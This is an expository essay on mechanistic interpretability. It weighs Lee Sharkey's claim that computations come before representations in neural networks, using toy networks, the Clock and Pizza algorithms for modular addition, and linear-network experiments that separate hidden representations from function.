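# Computations or representations: which is more fundamental in neural networks, and what follows for theories of concepts

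## The claim that computations come before representations

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers. Its behaviour depends on many numerical settings, whose values are set by a training process rather than a programmer. Nobody wrote the procedures that a trained network follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by looking inside the network. They have mostly done this by asking what its internal states stand for. For example, one group of neurons responds to curves in an image, and another to the names of cities. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as standing for it. A network's computation consists of the steps it carries out on its inputs and internal states.

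Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that this habit gets the order wrong. He proposed that computations in neural networks are more fundamental than representations, and that representations arise from them. He added that this bears on an old philosophical dispute about what concepts are. Sharkey works at the interpretability company Goodfire and is best known for early work on a tool for finding representations, so he was challenging the tradition from within.

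### A network small enough to read

The basic terms are easiest to fix on a toy case. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons (the ones between input and output) and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The network's parameters, or weights, are its six multipliers: 1, −1, −1 and 1 into the hidden neurons, and 1 and 1 out of them. Training sets the weights, and they don't change afterwards. For inputs 3 and 1, the hidden neurons take the values 2 and 0, and the output is 2. Those hidden values are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. For inputs 1 and 3, the activations are 0 and 2, and the output is still 2.

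The function of this network is the mapping from inputs to outputs, in this case the absolute difference between two numbers. The algorithm is the series of steps that gets there: subtract in both orders, replace the negative result with zero, add what is left. A function does not fix an algorithm. Consider a second network:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

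This network counts how many inputs are on and applies a correction when the count exceeds one. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the two networks compute the same function, since both output 1 when exactly one input is on.

| Inputs | Hidden activations, difference network | Hidden activations, counting network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
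| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the two networks have the same activations and the same output. But the hidden pair (1, 0) occurs in the difference network only when the first input is on and the second is off, while in the counting network it occurs whenever exactly one input is on. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or numerical state, from its content, which is what the state represents. Here the networks have the same vehicle, but its content appears to differ between them.

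### How features became the basic unit

Interpretability researchers call a property that a network represents a feature. In most of their work, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of neuron activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the working assumption its standard wording: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." This was the first of three claims. The second introduced weights, as the connections that join features into circuits. Olah and colleagues modelled the three claims on the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which was badly wrong, and they labelled their own as deliberately speculative. They meant them both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to understand them.

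The evidence they gave was less one-sided than the slogan. They offered seven arguments that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Four concerned what makes the neurons fire; for instance, artificial images optimised to excite them reliably contain curves. The other three came from the weights. One could read a curve-detecting procedure from the connections with earlier neurons, later neurons for circles and spirals used the curve detectors as one would expect, and a replica with hand-set weights behaved much like the original. So the original case for features already relied partly on how the network computes them and what it does with them. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the same series, went further. It compared a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a program and called the weights "the fundamental thing you want to understand", which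 is hard to reconcile with the slogan.

Researchers nevertheless continued to treat features as primary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. If large networks do this too, single neurons are the wrong place to look for features, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. By 2024 the primacy of features was more or less a textbook assumption. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) defined features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, though in the same passage they called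 the notion "central yet elusive".

### Sharkey's argument

That elusiveness is where Sharkey starts. He thinks the lack of a satisfactory definition is a serious defect in so basic an object, and that many of the field's conceptual troubles flow from it. Elhage and colleagues had said openly that they could not settle on a definition, and had worked with three candidates. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a paper Sharkey co-wrote, found fault with each:

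- If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat".
- If it is a property that humans can interpret, the definition excludes concepts that humans do not yet have.
- If it is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, the definition explains objects in one network by objects in another, which is close to circular.

One can resist this first step. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, agree that "feature", "mechanism" and "circuit" shift their meaning from paper to paper, but they define a feature as a subspace of the (possibly transformed) activation space and leave it to experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything. This definition is clear but very permissive, because the network may not use most subspaces, and Sharkey wanted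 to pick out the ones it does use.

He next argues that "mechanism", unlike "feature", has a formal definition. Informally, a mechanism is a part of the network's learned machinery that does one job and is usually necessary for only some inputs. Braun and colleagues formalize this by treating all the network's parameters as one long vector and splitting it into a sum of vectors, called parameter components. The components must add up to the original parameters, as few of them as possible should be necessary on any given input, and each should involve as little machinery as possible. They consider components that meet these conditions to be mechanisms.

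The difference network shows the idea. Put the three weights attached to the first hidden neuron in one component and the three attached to the second in another. The two add up to the whole network, and no input needs both. On the inputs 3 and 1 one can ablate the second component, that is, set its weights to zero, and the output is still 2. (In this toy the mechanisms coincide with neurons. In a realistic network one mechanism may be spread over many neurons and several layers, and finding it is a hard optimisation problem.)

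Sharkey then redefines features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". In the toy network, "the first number is larger than the second" is a feature because it activates the first component. "Cat or car" is a feature only of a network with a mechanism dedicated to that disjunction. Since features are now defined in terms of mechanisms, but mechanisms are not defined in terms of features, he concludes that mechanisms are the fundamental unit of neural networks. This conclusion is close to the general claim that computations are more fundamental than representations.

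Defining representations in terms of computations may not be enough to show that computations come first, because the order in which we define two things need not be the order in which they depend on each other. For example, doctors may define a disease by the test that detects it, but the disease does not depend on the test. The definition also doesn't fully settle what is represented. Suppose a network that computes the difference between two inputs only ever receives zeros and ones. Then "the first input is larger" and "the first input is on and the second off" describe exactly the same cases, and the definition doesn't determine which of them the network represents.

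Sharkey gave a better argument for the asymmetry in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He imagined a network that squeezes its inputs into a small space, rotates them there, and expands them again. The rotation is a step in the algorithm, but it corresponds to no feature, because it applies to every input and no property of the input sets it off. On Sharkey's definition, however, every feature must have a mechanism. If real networks contain many steps like the rotation, even a complete list of their features would leave out part of what they do. This was a thought experiment, though, and Sharkey could not recall whether his team had got their method to work on it.

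### How firmly he holds it

Sharkey makes this claim tentatively in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, which opens with the warning "Vague and handwavy". He grants that some of his claims are in an important sense subjective and rest on implicit definitions that others may reasonably reject. He also stresses that his approach resolves the field's puzzles only "in theory", because the methods of the time did not scale.

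The methods have since improved, but caution about mechanisms has, if anything, grown. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), again including Sharkey, decompose the parameters of a small, 67-million-parameter language model. They say they make no strong assumption about what a mechanism is, and add in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The formal definition that gave mechanisms their advantage over features in 2025 is less useful if there may be nothing outside toy networks that it applies to.

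He was even more conciliatory when talking to Filan. He said that representations and mechanisms are not perfect duals of each other, but that the choice between them is "more a matter of perspective" and depends on which is convenient to think about at the time. He also had not decided whether a network has one true decomposition or whether people just prefer the shortest description they can find. If the second is right, mechanisms are partly a product of how people like to describe things, and it is odd to call them more fundamental than representations.

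Adam Shai raised the sharpest objection in the comments under the post. He rewrote the paragraphs that argue for mechanisms, changing hardly a word, so that they argued for an invented programme called "Activation Decomposition", in which mechanisms are circuits of linearly decomposed activations. Features were again properties of the input that activate mechanisms, and mechanisms were again fundamental. Shai added that people who call features fundamental usually mean, without spelling it out, features that affect what the network does. Sharkey answered that decomposing parameters keeps most of the older ideas and is meant to solve their outstanding problems, and that he expects it to clear up confusion about words like "feature". That is a reasonable hope, but it does not explain why the argument should favour parameters over activations. Shai's parody does not refute the claim that mechanisms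 come before features, only the inference that one must look for mechanisms in the weights.

### Representations as a leaky abstraction

Sharkey's central claim is that representations result from computations "to the extent that they aren't just a leaky abstraction", and he suspects that they might be.

The phrase "leaky abstraction" comes from software and means a simplified description that fails in some cases because details it hides affect the outcome. For example, programming languages let a programmer treat a variable as holding the number 0.1, but the machine usually stores a binary fraction, and no binary fraction equals one tenth exactly. This makes no difference for nearly every purpose. But in most languages, checking whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 returns false, because the stored sum is about 0.30000000000000004. A programmer who does not know how the machine stores numbers cannot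 explain this result.

"This direction stands for cats" could be a description of the same sort. Under superposition the directions overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A small value along the cat direction is therefore sometimes interference from another feature rather than a faint trace of cat. Whether that interference matters depends on how the later weights filter it.

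Sharkey's sentence contains two claims with different implications. If representations result from computations, they are real but derivative. If they are just a leaky abstraction, describing a network in terms of them is convenient but fails in some cases, and there may be nothing exact for the computations to produce. Leakiness alone is also a weak reason to treat algorithms as more fundamental than representations. The algorithm "subtract in both orders and add" is also a simplified description of what a chip does with rounded binary numbers, and it fails in the same places as the arithmetic.

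### Four readings of "more fundamental"

The claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others where they were.

On a *constitutive* reading, a state represents something only because of the part it plays in a computation. Suppose the outgoing weight of the second hidden neuron in the difference network is set to zero. The neuron still takes the value 2 on the inputs 1 and 3, and an observer could still read the difference off it, but nothing in the network depends on it any more. On this reading, the neuron no longer represents the difference. This follows from defining a representation as a state that the system uses, but anyone who counts all readable information as representation will reject it. Joshi and colleagues lean towards the stricter view when they warn that being able to predict a model's refusals from one layer's activations does not justify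 claiming that the model represents refusal there.

The *individuative* reading, which is more contentious, concerns which representation a state is. Changing the outgoing weights of the difference network from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1 makes the output the signed difference, $x_1 - x_2$, but leaves every hidden activation the same on every input. If content depends only on what a state indicates about the input, the second neuron still represents the amount by which the second number exceeds the first. If content depends on conceptual role, the part a state plays in inference and later processing, the neuron's content may have changed, since its activity used to raise the output and now lowers it. One can accept the constitutive reading and reject the individuative one by holding that a state must have some use in order to represent at all, but that its link to the input settles what it represents.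 Even then, that link depends on the incoming weights, as the shared pair (1, 0) in the table showed.

A third, *explanatory*, reading holds that computations account for behaviour better than representations do. When the two toy networks receive the inputs 5 and 2, which lie outside the table, the difference network outputs 3 and the counting network outputs −5. We could have predicted this from the weights but not from the outputs in the table. Sharkey applies the same idea to the puzzle of why a language model's directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen are similar. He hypothesises that the network arranges them this way because it will later apply the same "German" computation to all of them. He concedes that the computations may have an unexplained arrangement of their own, in which case a similar puzzle would remain. At least in the toy case, a rival explanation appeals to the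 contents of the representations, namely that one network holds differences and the other holds a count. This predicts the outputs just as well once one adds how the last step combines the hidden values.

The last reading is *methodological*, and on it researchers should decompose parameters before activations. Braun and colleagues call this a "parameters-first" approach, in contrast to the "activations-first" approach of the sparse autoencoder. This is advice, so it should be judged by its results. Someone could hold that representations depend entirely on computation and still start from activations because the tools work better. Researchers may also be able to combine the two starting points. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits all 72 weight matrices of the language model GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, but grounds the split in activation space. Removing one pair of these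 components from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern in a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. If such hybrids turn out best, there will be much less reason to begin with parameters, but the constitutive reading will be unaffected.

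## Modular addition: similar representations, different algorithms

The difference network and the counting network had hand-set weights. Small networks trained on modular addition are a similar case, but with learned weights. Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts again after twelve. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, both less than a modulus $p$, and must output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$.

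The networks in this literature have much the same design. Each number has an embedding, a vector of weights that the network looks up when that number is an input. The network combines the embeddings of the two numbers being added, passes the result through a layer of hidden neurons, and outputs a score, or logit, for every possible answer $c$. It predicts the answer with the highest logit.

### Why the numbers lie on circles

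In many trained networks the embeddings form circles. The number $a$ is at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. On a clock face, where $p = 12$, each number is 30 degrees past the previous one if $k = 1$. If $k = 5$ the step is 150 degrees, and the numbers fill the same twelve positions in a different order. A circle suits modular addition because $p$ steps lead back to the start, and adding $b$ rotates a point by the angle of $b$.

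This explains why a circle would work, but not why training finds one. For two-layer networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how each neuron starts with several frequencies, whose initial sizes and alignment determine which one dominates after training. The trained network then combines its frequencies in something like a majority vote. But training doesn't always produce circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that only 34 percent of their successful one-layer networks passed a strict test of circularity, as did at most 12 percent of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

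### The Clock

The earlier reverse-engineering result comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, with $p = 113$ and 30 percent of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. They concluded that the trained network multiplies sines and cosines, using two school identities:

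$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The result is a point on the circle at the angle of the sum. To score a candidate $c$, the network compares this point with the position of $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. On the clock face, 3 and 5 lie at 90 and 150 degrees. The products give the point (−0.5, −0.866), which lies at 240 degrees, the position of 8.

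The network adds up such scores over five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that these five account for 95 percent of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the error considerably, while keeping only these five lowered it by 70 percent. Zhong and colleagues later named this algorithm the Clock.

### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply one input by the other. In a standard transformer, the attention layer can do this because the weights it uses to mix the two embeddings depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with $p = 59$ whose attention layer mixes the embeddings in fixed proportions, so it can only add them. The network still reached perfect accuracy, and its embeddings still formed circles.

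They called its algorithm the Pizza, because it works inside the circle and not on the rim. It starts by averaging the two embedding vectors:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The average has length $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Its angle is half the summed angle, plus a half-turn when $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is negative. Doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum in both cases, because the half-turn becomes a full turn.

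For 3 and 5, the average of the vectors at 90 and 150 degrees lies at 120 degrees and has length 0.866. Doubling the angle gives 240 degrees, which is 8. Other pairs with the same answer have averages on the same line through the centre, but at different distances from it:

| Inputs | Clock, after multiplying | Pizza, after averaging | Pizza, after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 240°, length 1 | 120°, length 1 | 240°, length 1 |
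| 3 and 5 | 240°, length 1 | 120°, length 0.866 | 240°, length 0.866 |
| 2 and 6 | 240°, length 1 | 120°, length 0.5 | 240°, length 0.5 |
| 0 and 8 | 240°, length 1 | 300°, length 0.5 | 240°, length 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 240°, length 1 | length 0, no angle | no answer |

The doubling step doesn't need multiplication either, because it can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, as in the difference network. The average for 3 and 5 is (−0.433, 0.75), so the first coordinate of the doubled vector is roughly 0.433 − 0.75 = −0.317. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives a second coordinate of −0.612. The doubled vector therefore points to about 243 degrees, which is still closest to 8. In one simplified network, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons that serve a single circle and together produce a wave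 at twice the original frequency. Their evidence for their transformers was weaker. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling by running every possible input through the neurons, without explaining how the neurons achieve it.

The final score for a candidate $c$ is the Clock's score multiplied by the length of the average:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

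This extra factor is the Pizza's weakness. The numbers 0 and 6 lie at opposite ends of the clock face, so their vectors average to zero, and at this frequency the average doesn't indicate their sum. The vectors for 1 and 7 also average to zero, so no later step can distinguish the two pairs from the average alone, even though one pair sums to 6 and the other to 8. The Clock's products for 0 and 6 instead give (−1, 0), which lies at 180 degrees, the position of 6.

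An odd modulus like 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still produce very short vectors. A Pizza network therefore relies on several circles, as numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles with twice the angle between consecutive numbers. On a clock face, this doubling would place both 0 and 6 at 0 degrees, so their average would also be at 0 degrees. The network then favours 6, which is in the opposite direction on the original circle, at 180 degrees.

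By the end of training, however, the network hardly depended on these extra circles. They remained clearly visible in the embeddings, but removing them reduced accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in a network whose embeddings had six prominent frequencies, since later layers made significant use of only five. If a representation must be a state that the system uses, as the constitutive reading holds, finding a circle doesn't even establish that the network represents numbers with it.

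### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared the fixed-attention network with a standard one and devised two metrics to distinguish them. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza algorithm, in which that logit depends on how far apart the inputs are. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

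Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a small change to the embedding of $a$ and the same change to the embedding of $b$ affect a logit. The effects should match if the network averages the embeddings first, but they generally should not if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99 percent in the fixed-attention network and 33 percent in the standard one.

A more direct test stripped the embeddings down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network then answered only 33 percent of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the stripped-down fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

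To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set between the two extremes. Networks were more likely to learn the Clock when attention could vary more freely with the input, and the transition was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention, perhaps because width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. But architecture did not fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, a very wide network with full attention also learned something that met their definition of a Pizza. In another network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

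### One algorithm or two?

Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors dispute that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 3 + 5 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4, and 8 is the only whole number below 12 that fits both. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are near each other on its circle, and the network picks the number that is in all of these sets. The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

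This claim is about a more abstract level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a graph-search algorithm that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different in detail. If an algorithm is a series of steps, multiplying and averaging are still different algorithms. So anyone who thinks computation is fundamental has to say at what level of detail two computations count as the same.

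Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim: the trained "Clock" networks average too. They start from the finding that the input to a typical neuron in the first hidden layer is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves have the same phase $\varphi$, then

$$\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

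The brackets on the right contain the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, which is twice the Pizza's average. A group of such neurons therefore receives no information about the inputs beyond that vector. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the phases mostly match under both fixed and standard attention. They also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons, and the points filled a disc, as expected under the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

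If they are right, a trained "Clock" network given 3 and 5 also forms the short vector at 120 degrees, and the multiplication in the worked example describes an algorithm that training doesn't produce. But some of the evidence points the other way, including some of their own:

- On a statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are, the two attention designs differ by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, although only by 0.21 in distance irrelevance. Both are also far from networks that simply add the embeddings, which is odd if all three use the same algorithm.
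- Under standard attention, a few neurons receive a wave in $a + b$ as well. Averaging can't supply this, so the attention layer must be doing a little of the Clock's multiplication.
- Nanda and colleagues found that a plain wave in $a + b$ explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in each signal their network read from its hidden neurons. With the Pizza's extra factor, the figure would be about 81 percent ($8/\pi^2$).

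The trained "Clock" networks are probably hybrids that start with something close to the Pizza's disc but depend less than the Pizza does on the distance between the inputs. Researchers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and also mentions the 2025 work that unifies them.

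The contrast is clearer in the design that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Its neurons receive all four coordinates, so the points form a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. The pair 0 and 6 gives (1, 0, −1, 0), while 1 and 7 gives (0.866, 0.5, −0.866, −0.5). These pairs are separate points on the torus but both fall at the centre of the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened torus and both as leading to the same final circle. Even so, the networks have different information available at the same stage. This design is a less clear example of shared embeddings, however, because Zhong and colleagues found that side-by-side networks form circles less often.

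### What a circle leaves open

We cannot infer a network's algorithm from a circular embedding alone. Even if training never produces a pure Clock, one could build two networks that use the same circle, one that multiplies and another that averages.

The same caution applies to language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J represents numbers on helices and builds a helix for $a + b$ in its later layers. The paper takes this helix as compelling evidence that GPT-J and two other models use the Clock. However, the Pizza also produces a vector at the angle of the sum, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the two algorithms. A vector at half that angle in an earlier layer would suggest the Pizza, as would answers that become less certain as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

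The case gives some support to the explanatory reading, on which computations account for behaviour better than representations do. We can predict which sums a stripped-down network will get wrong if we know that it averages the numbers' positions on a circle, but not if we know only that the numbers lie on one. But someone who puts representations first can reply that the embedding is only the first of several representations. Given 0 and 6, the Clock later produces a vector at 180 degrees, while the Pizza produces one of length zero. A researcher who recorded the activations at every layer might therefore identify the algorithm without mentioning computations. Zhong and colleagues describe the switch between the two algorithms as a "representational" transition.

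The networks do not compute quite the same function either. They agree on the top answer, but their logits must differ, since distance irrelevance depends only on logits and differs sharply between the networks. Modular addition therefore shows that one layer's representation can fail to determine the algorithm, but not that the representations at all layers together would fail to. Testing that would require networks whose outputs match exactly while their hidden activity differs, or the reverse.

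## Experiments that separate what a network computes from how it represents

It is easy to construct networks whose outputs match exactly while their hidden activity differs. The simplest are two-layer linear networks, which have no step like $\max(0, x)$ between the layers. Such a network multiplies the input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get its hidden activations $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output $y$. Now take any invertible matrix $G$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $G^{-1}$, undoes. Replace $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

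$$y = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

The output is the same for every input, but the hidden activations are now $Gh$.

For example, take a network that outputs the sum and the difference of two numbers, and transform it with a particular $G$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

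$$GW_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Hidden activations, original | Hidden activations, transformed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two hidden vectors are at right angles in the original network, as if the inputs had nothing in common, but only 18 degrees apart in the transformed one. Other choices of $G$ could move them to any two positions that are not on the same line through the origin. It is even easier to change the function while keeping the hidden activity the same, because this only requires changing $W_2$.

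This separates representation from function, but not from computation. The original network adds its two hidden values to get the sum, while the transformed one copies the second value. Their weights must differ, because identical weights would produce identical activations for the same input. In this example, a researcher who recorded every layer could also recover the weights of both networks. The hidden vectors in the table are the columns of the first weight matrix, and together with the outputs they determine the second matrix.

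### When the task does determine the representation

Lukas Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can minimise its error on a dataset, assuming that the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. (A different Braun worked with Sharkey on decomposing parameters.) Such a network often has more freedom than $G$ provides, because its hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels it. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solve it optimally and make a plot of the hidden activity look like an elephant.

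They compared representations using the matrix of dot products between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. For the two networks above, these matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A representation is task-agnostic if the matrix of dot products between hidden activations depends on which optimal weights the network has, and task-specific if the training data determine that matrix completely. Among optimal networks, those with the smallest total squared weights have task-specific representations, as do those that minimise the squared size of the hidden activations plus that of $W_2$. The hidden activity in these networks can still rotate or flip without changing the dot products.

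Robustness to noise may explain why a network would end up with such a representation, but it depends on where the noise is. Noise in the inputs passes through the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same in both example networks. If each input has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, both networks gain an expected squared error of $4\sigma^2$. Noise in the weights is different. If every weight has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the extra error, averaged over the two inputs in the table, is

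$$\sigma^2\left(\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2\right) + 4\sigma^4$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 6 for the original network and 21 for the transformed one, so the same disturbance does about 3.5 times as much damage to the second.

Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data requires a task-specific representation, but robustness to noise in the parameters does. They suggest that this is why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, often arrive at similar representations, since many training methods favour small weights. However, their theorems describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. A network like the elephant example is possible but unlikely to arise by chance.

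Transforming by $G$ usually changes the output of a nonlinear network, because $\max(0, x)$ does not generally commute with $G$. One can still change the representation while preserving the output by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or by adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero. Braun, Grant and Saxe instead used optimisation to reshape a network that classifies handwritten digits until its activations on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any image in the training set.

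Two things weaken the nonlinear evidence. First, keeping the predicted classes is a looser requirement than keeping the outputs. Second, on the constitutive reading, adding a neuron with no outgoing weight doesn't change what the network represents, because nothing in the network uses that neuron.

### Different geometry or different information?

One could object that $h$ and $Gh$ are the same representation in different coordinates, because anything we can work out from $h$ we can also work out from $Gh$ by first applying $G^{-1}$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as similar when they contain the same information about the input. By that definition, the example networks have the same representation.

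Almudévar and Ortega also prove that representations that are similar in this sense can support exactly the same tasks. The converse fails because two representations can both suffice for one task but differ in what else they keep. This is compatible with the dissociation found by Braun, Grant and Saxe, because whether a representation can support a task depends on what an ideal later layer could do with the activations, while a network's function depends on what its actual later layers do. Almudévar and Ortega treat similarity as relative to the observer, so two representations may look different to someone who allows only rotations but identical to someone who allows any linear map.

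*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about the last hidden layer of many classifiers and language models. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output for every input, and both use all the dimensions of that layer, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Almost equal probabilities are not enough. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose probabilities become arbitrarily close while no linear map relates their representations. Two separately trained models never match exactly, so in practice the theorem does not guarantee that their representations are linearly related.

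### Two features learned equally well

Networks built by hand can have strange representations that training would never produce, so we also need evidence from trained ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several properties of an input through separate outputs. They called these properties features and made each one responsible for exactly one output, so that all of them mattered equally to the task. (What they call "computation" is the function.)

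In the basic experiment the inputs were strings of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, $A$. The hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The remaining inputs were random noise, which the network had to learn to ignore. The two features were statistically independent, and each was present in half of the examples. After training on 4,096 examples, a network with four hidden layers computed both features perfectly on new ones.

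Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explains. They used linear regression to predict the activations from each feature's value and tested the predictions on fresh data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent.

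A network can compute two features equally well even when one accounts for much more of the variance in its hidden layer. Suppose one hidden neuron is at 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is at 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 percent of the total. If the outgoing weights are 1/3 and 1, both outputs are still 1 or −1, so the difference in variance comes only from the choice of $G$.

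Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's share of the activity keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

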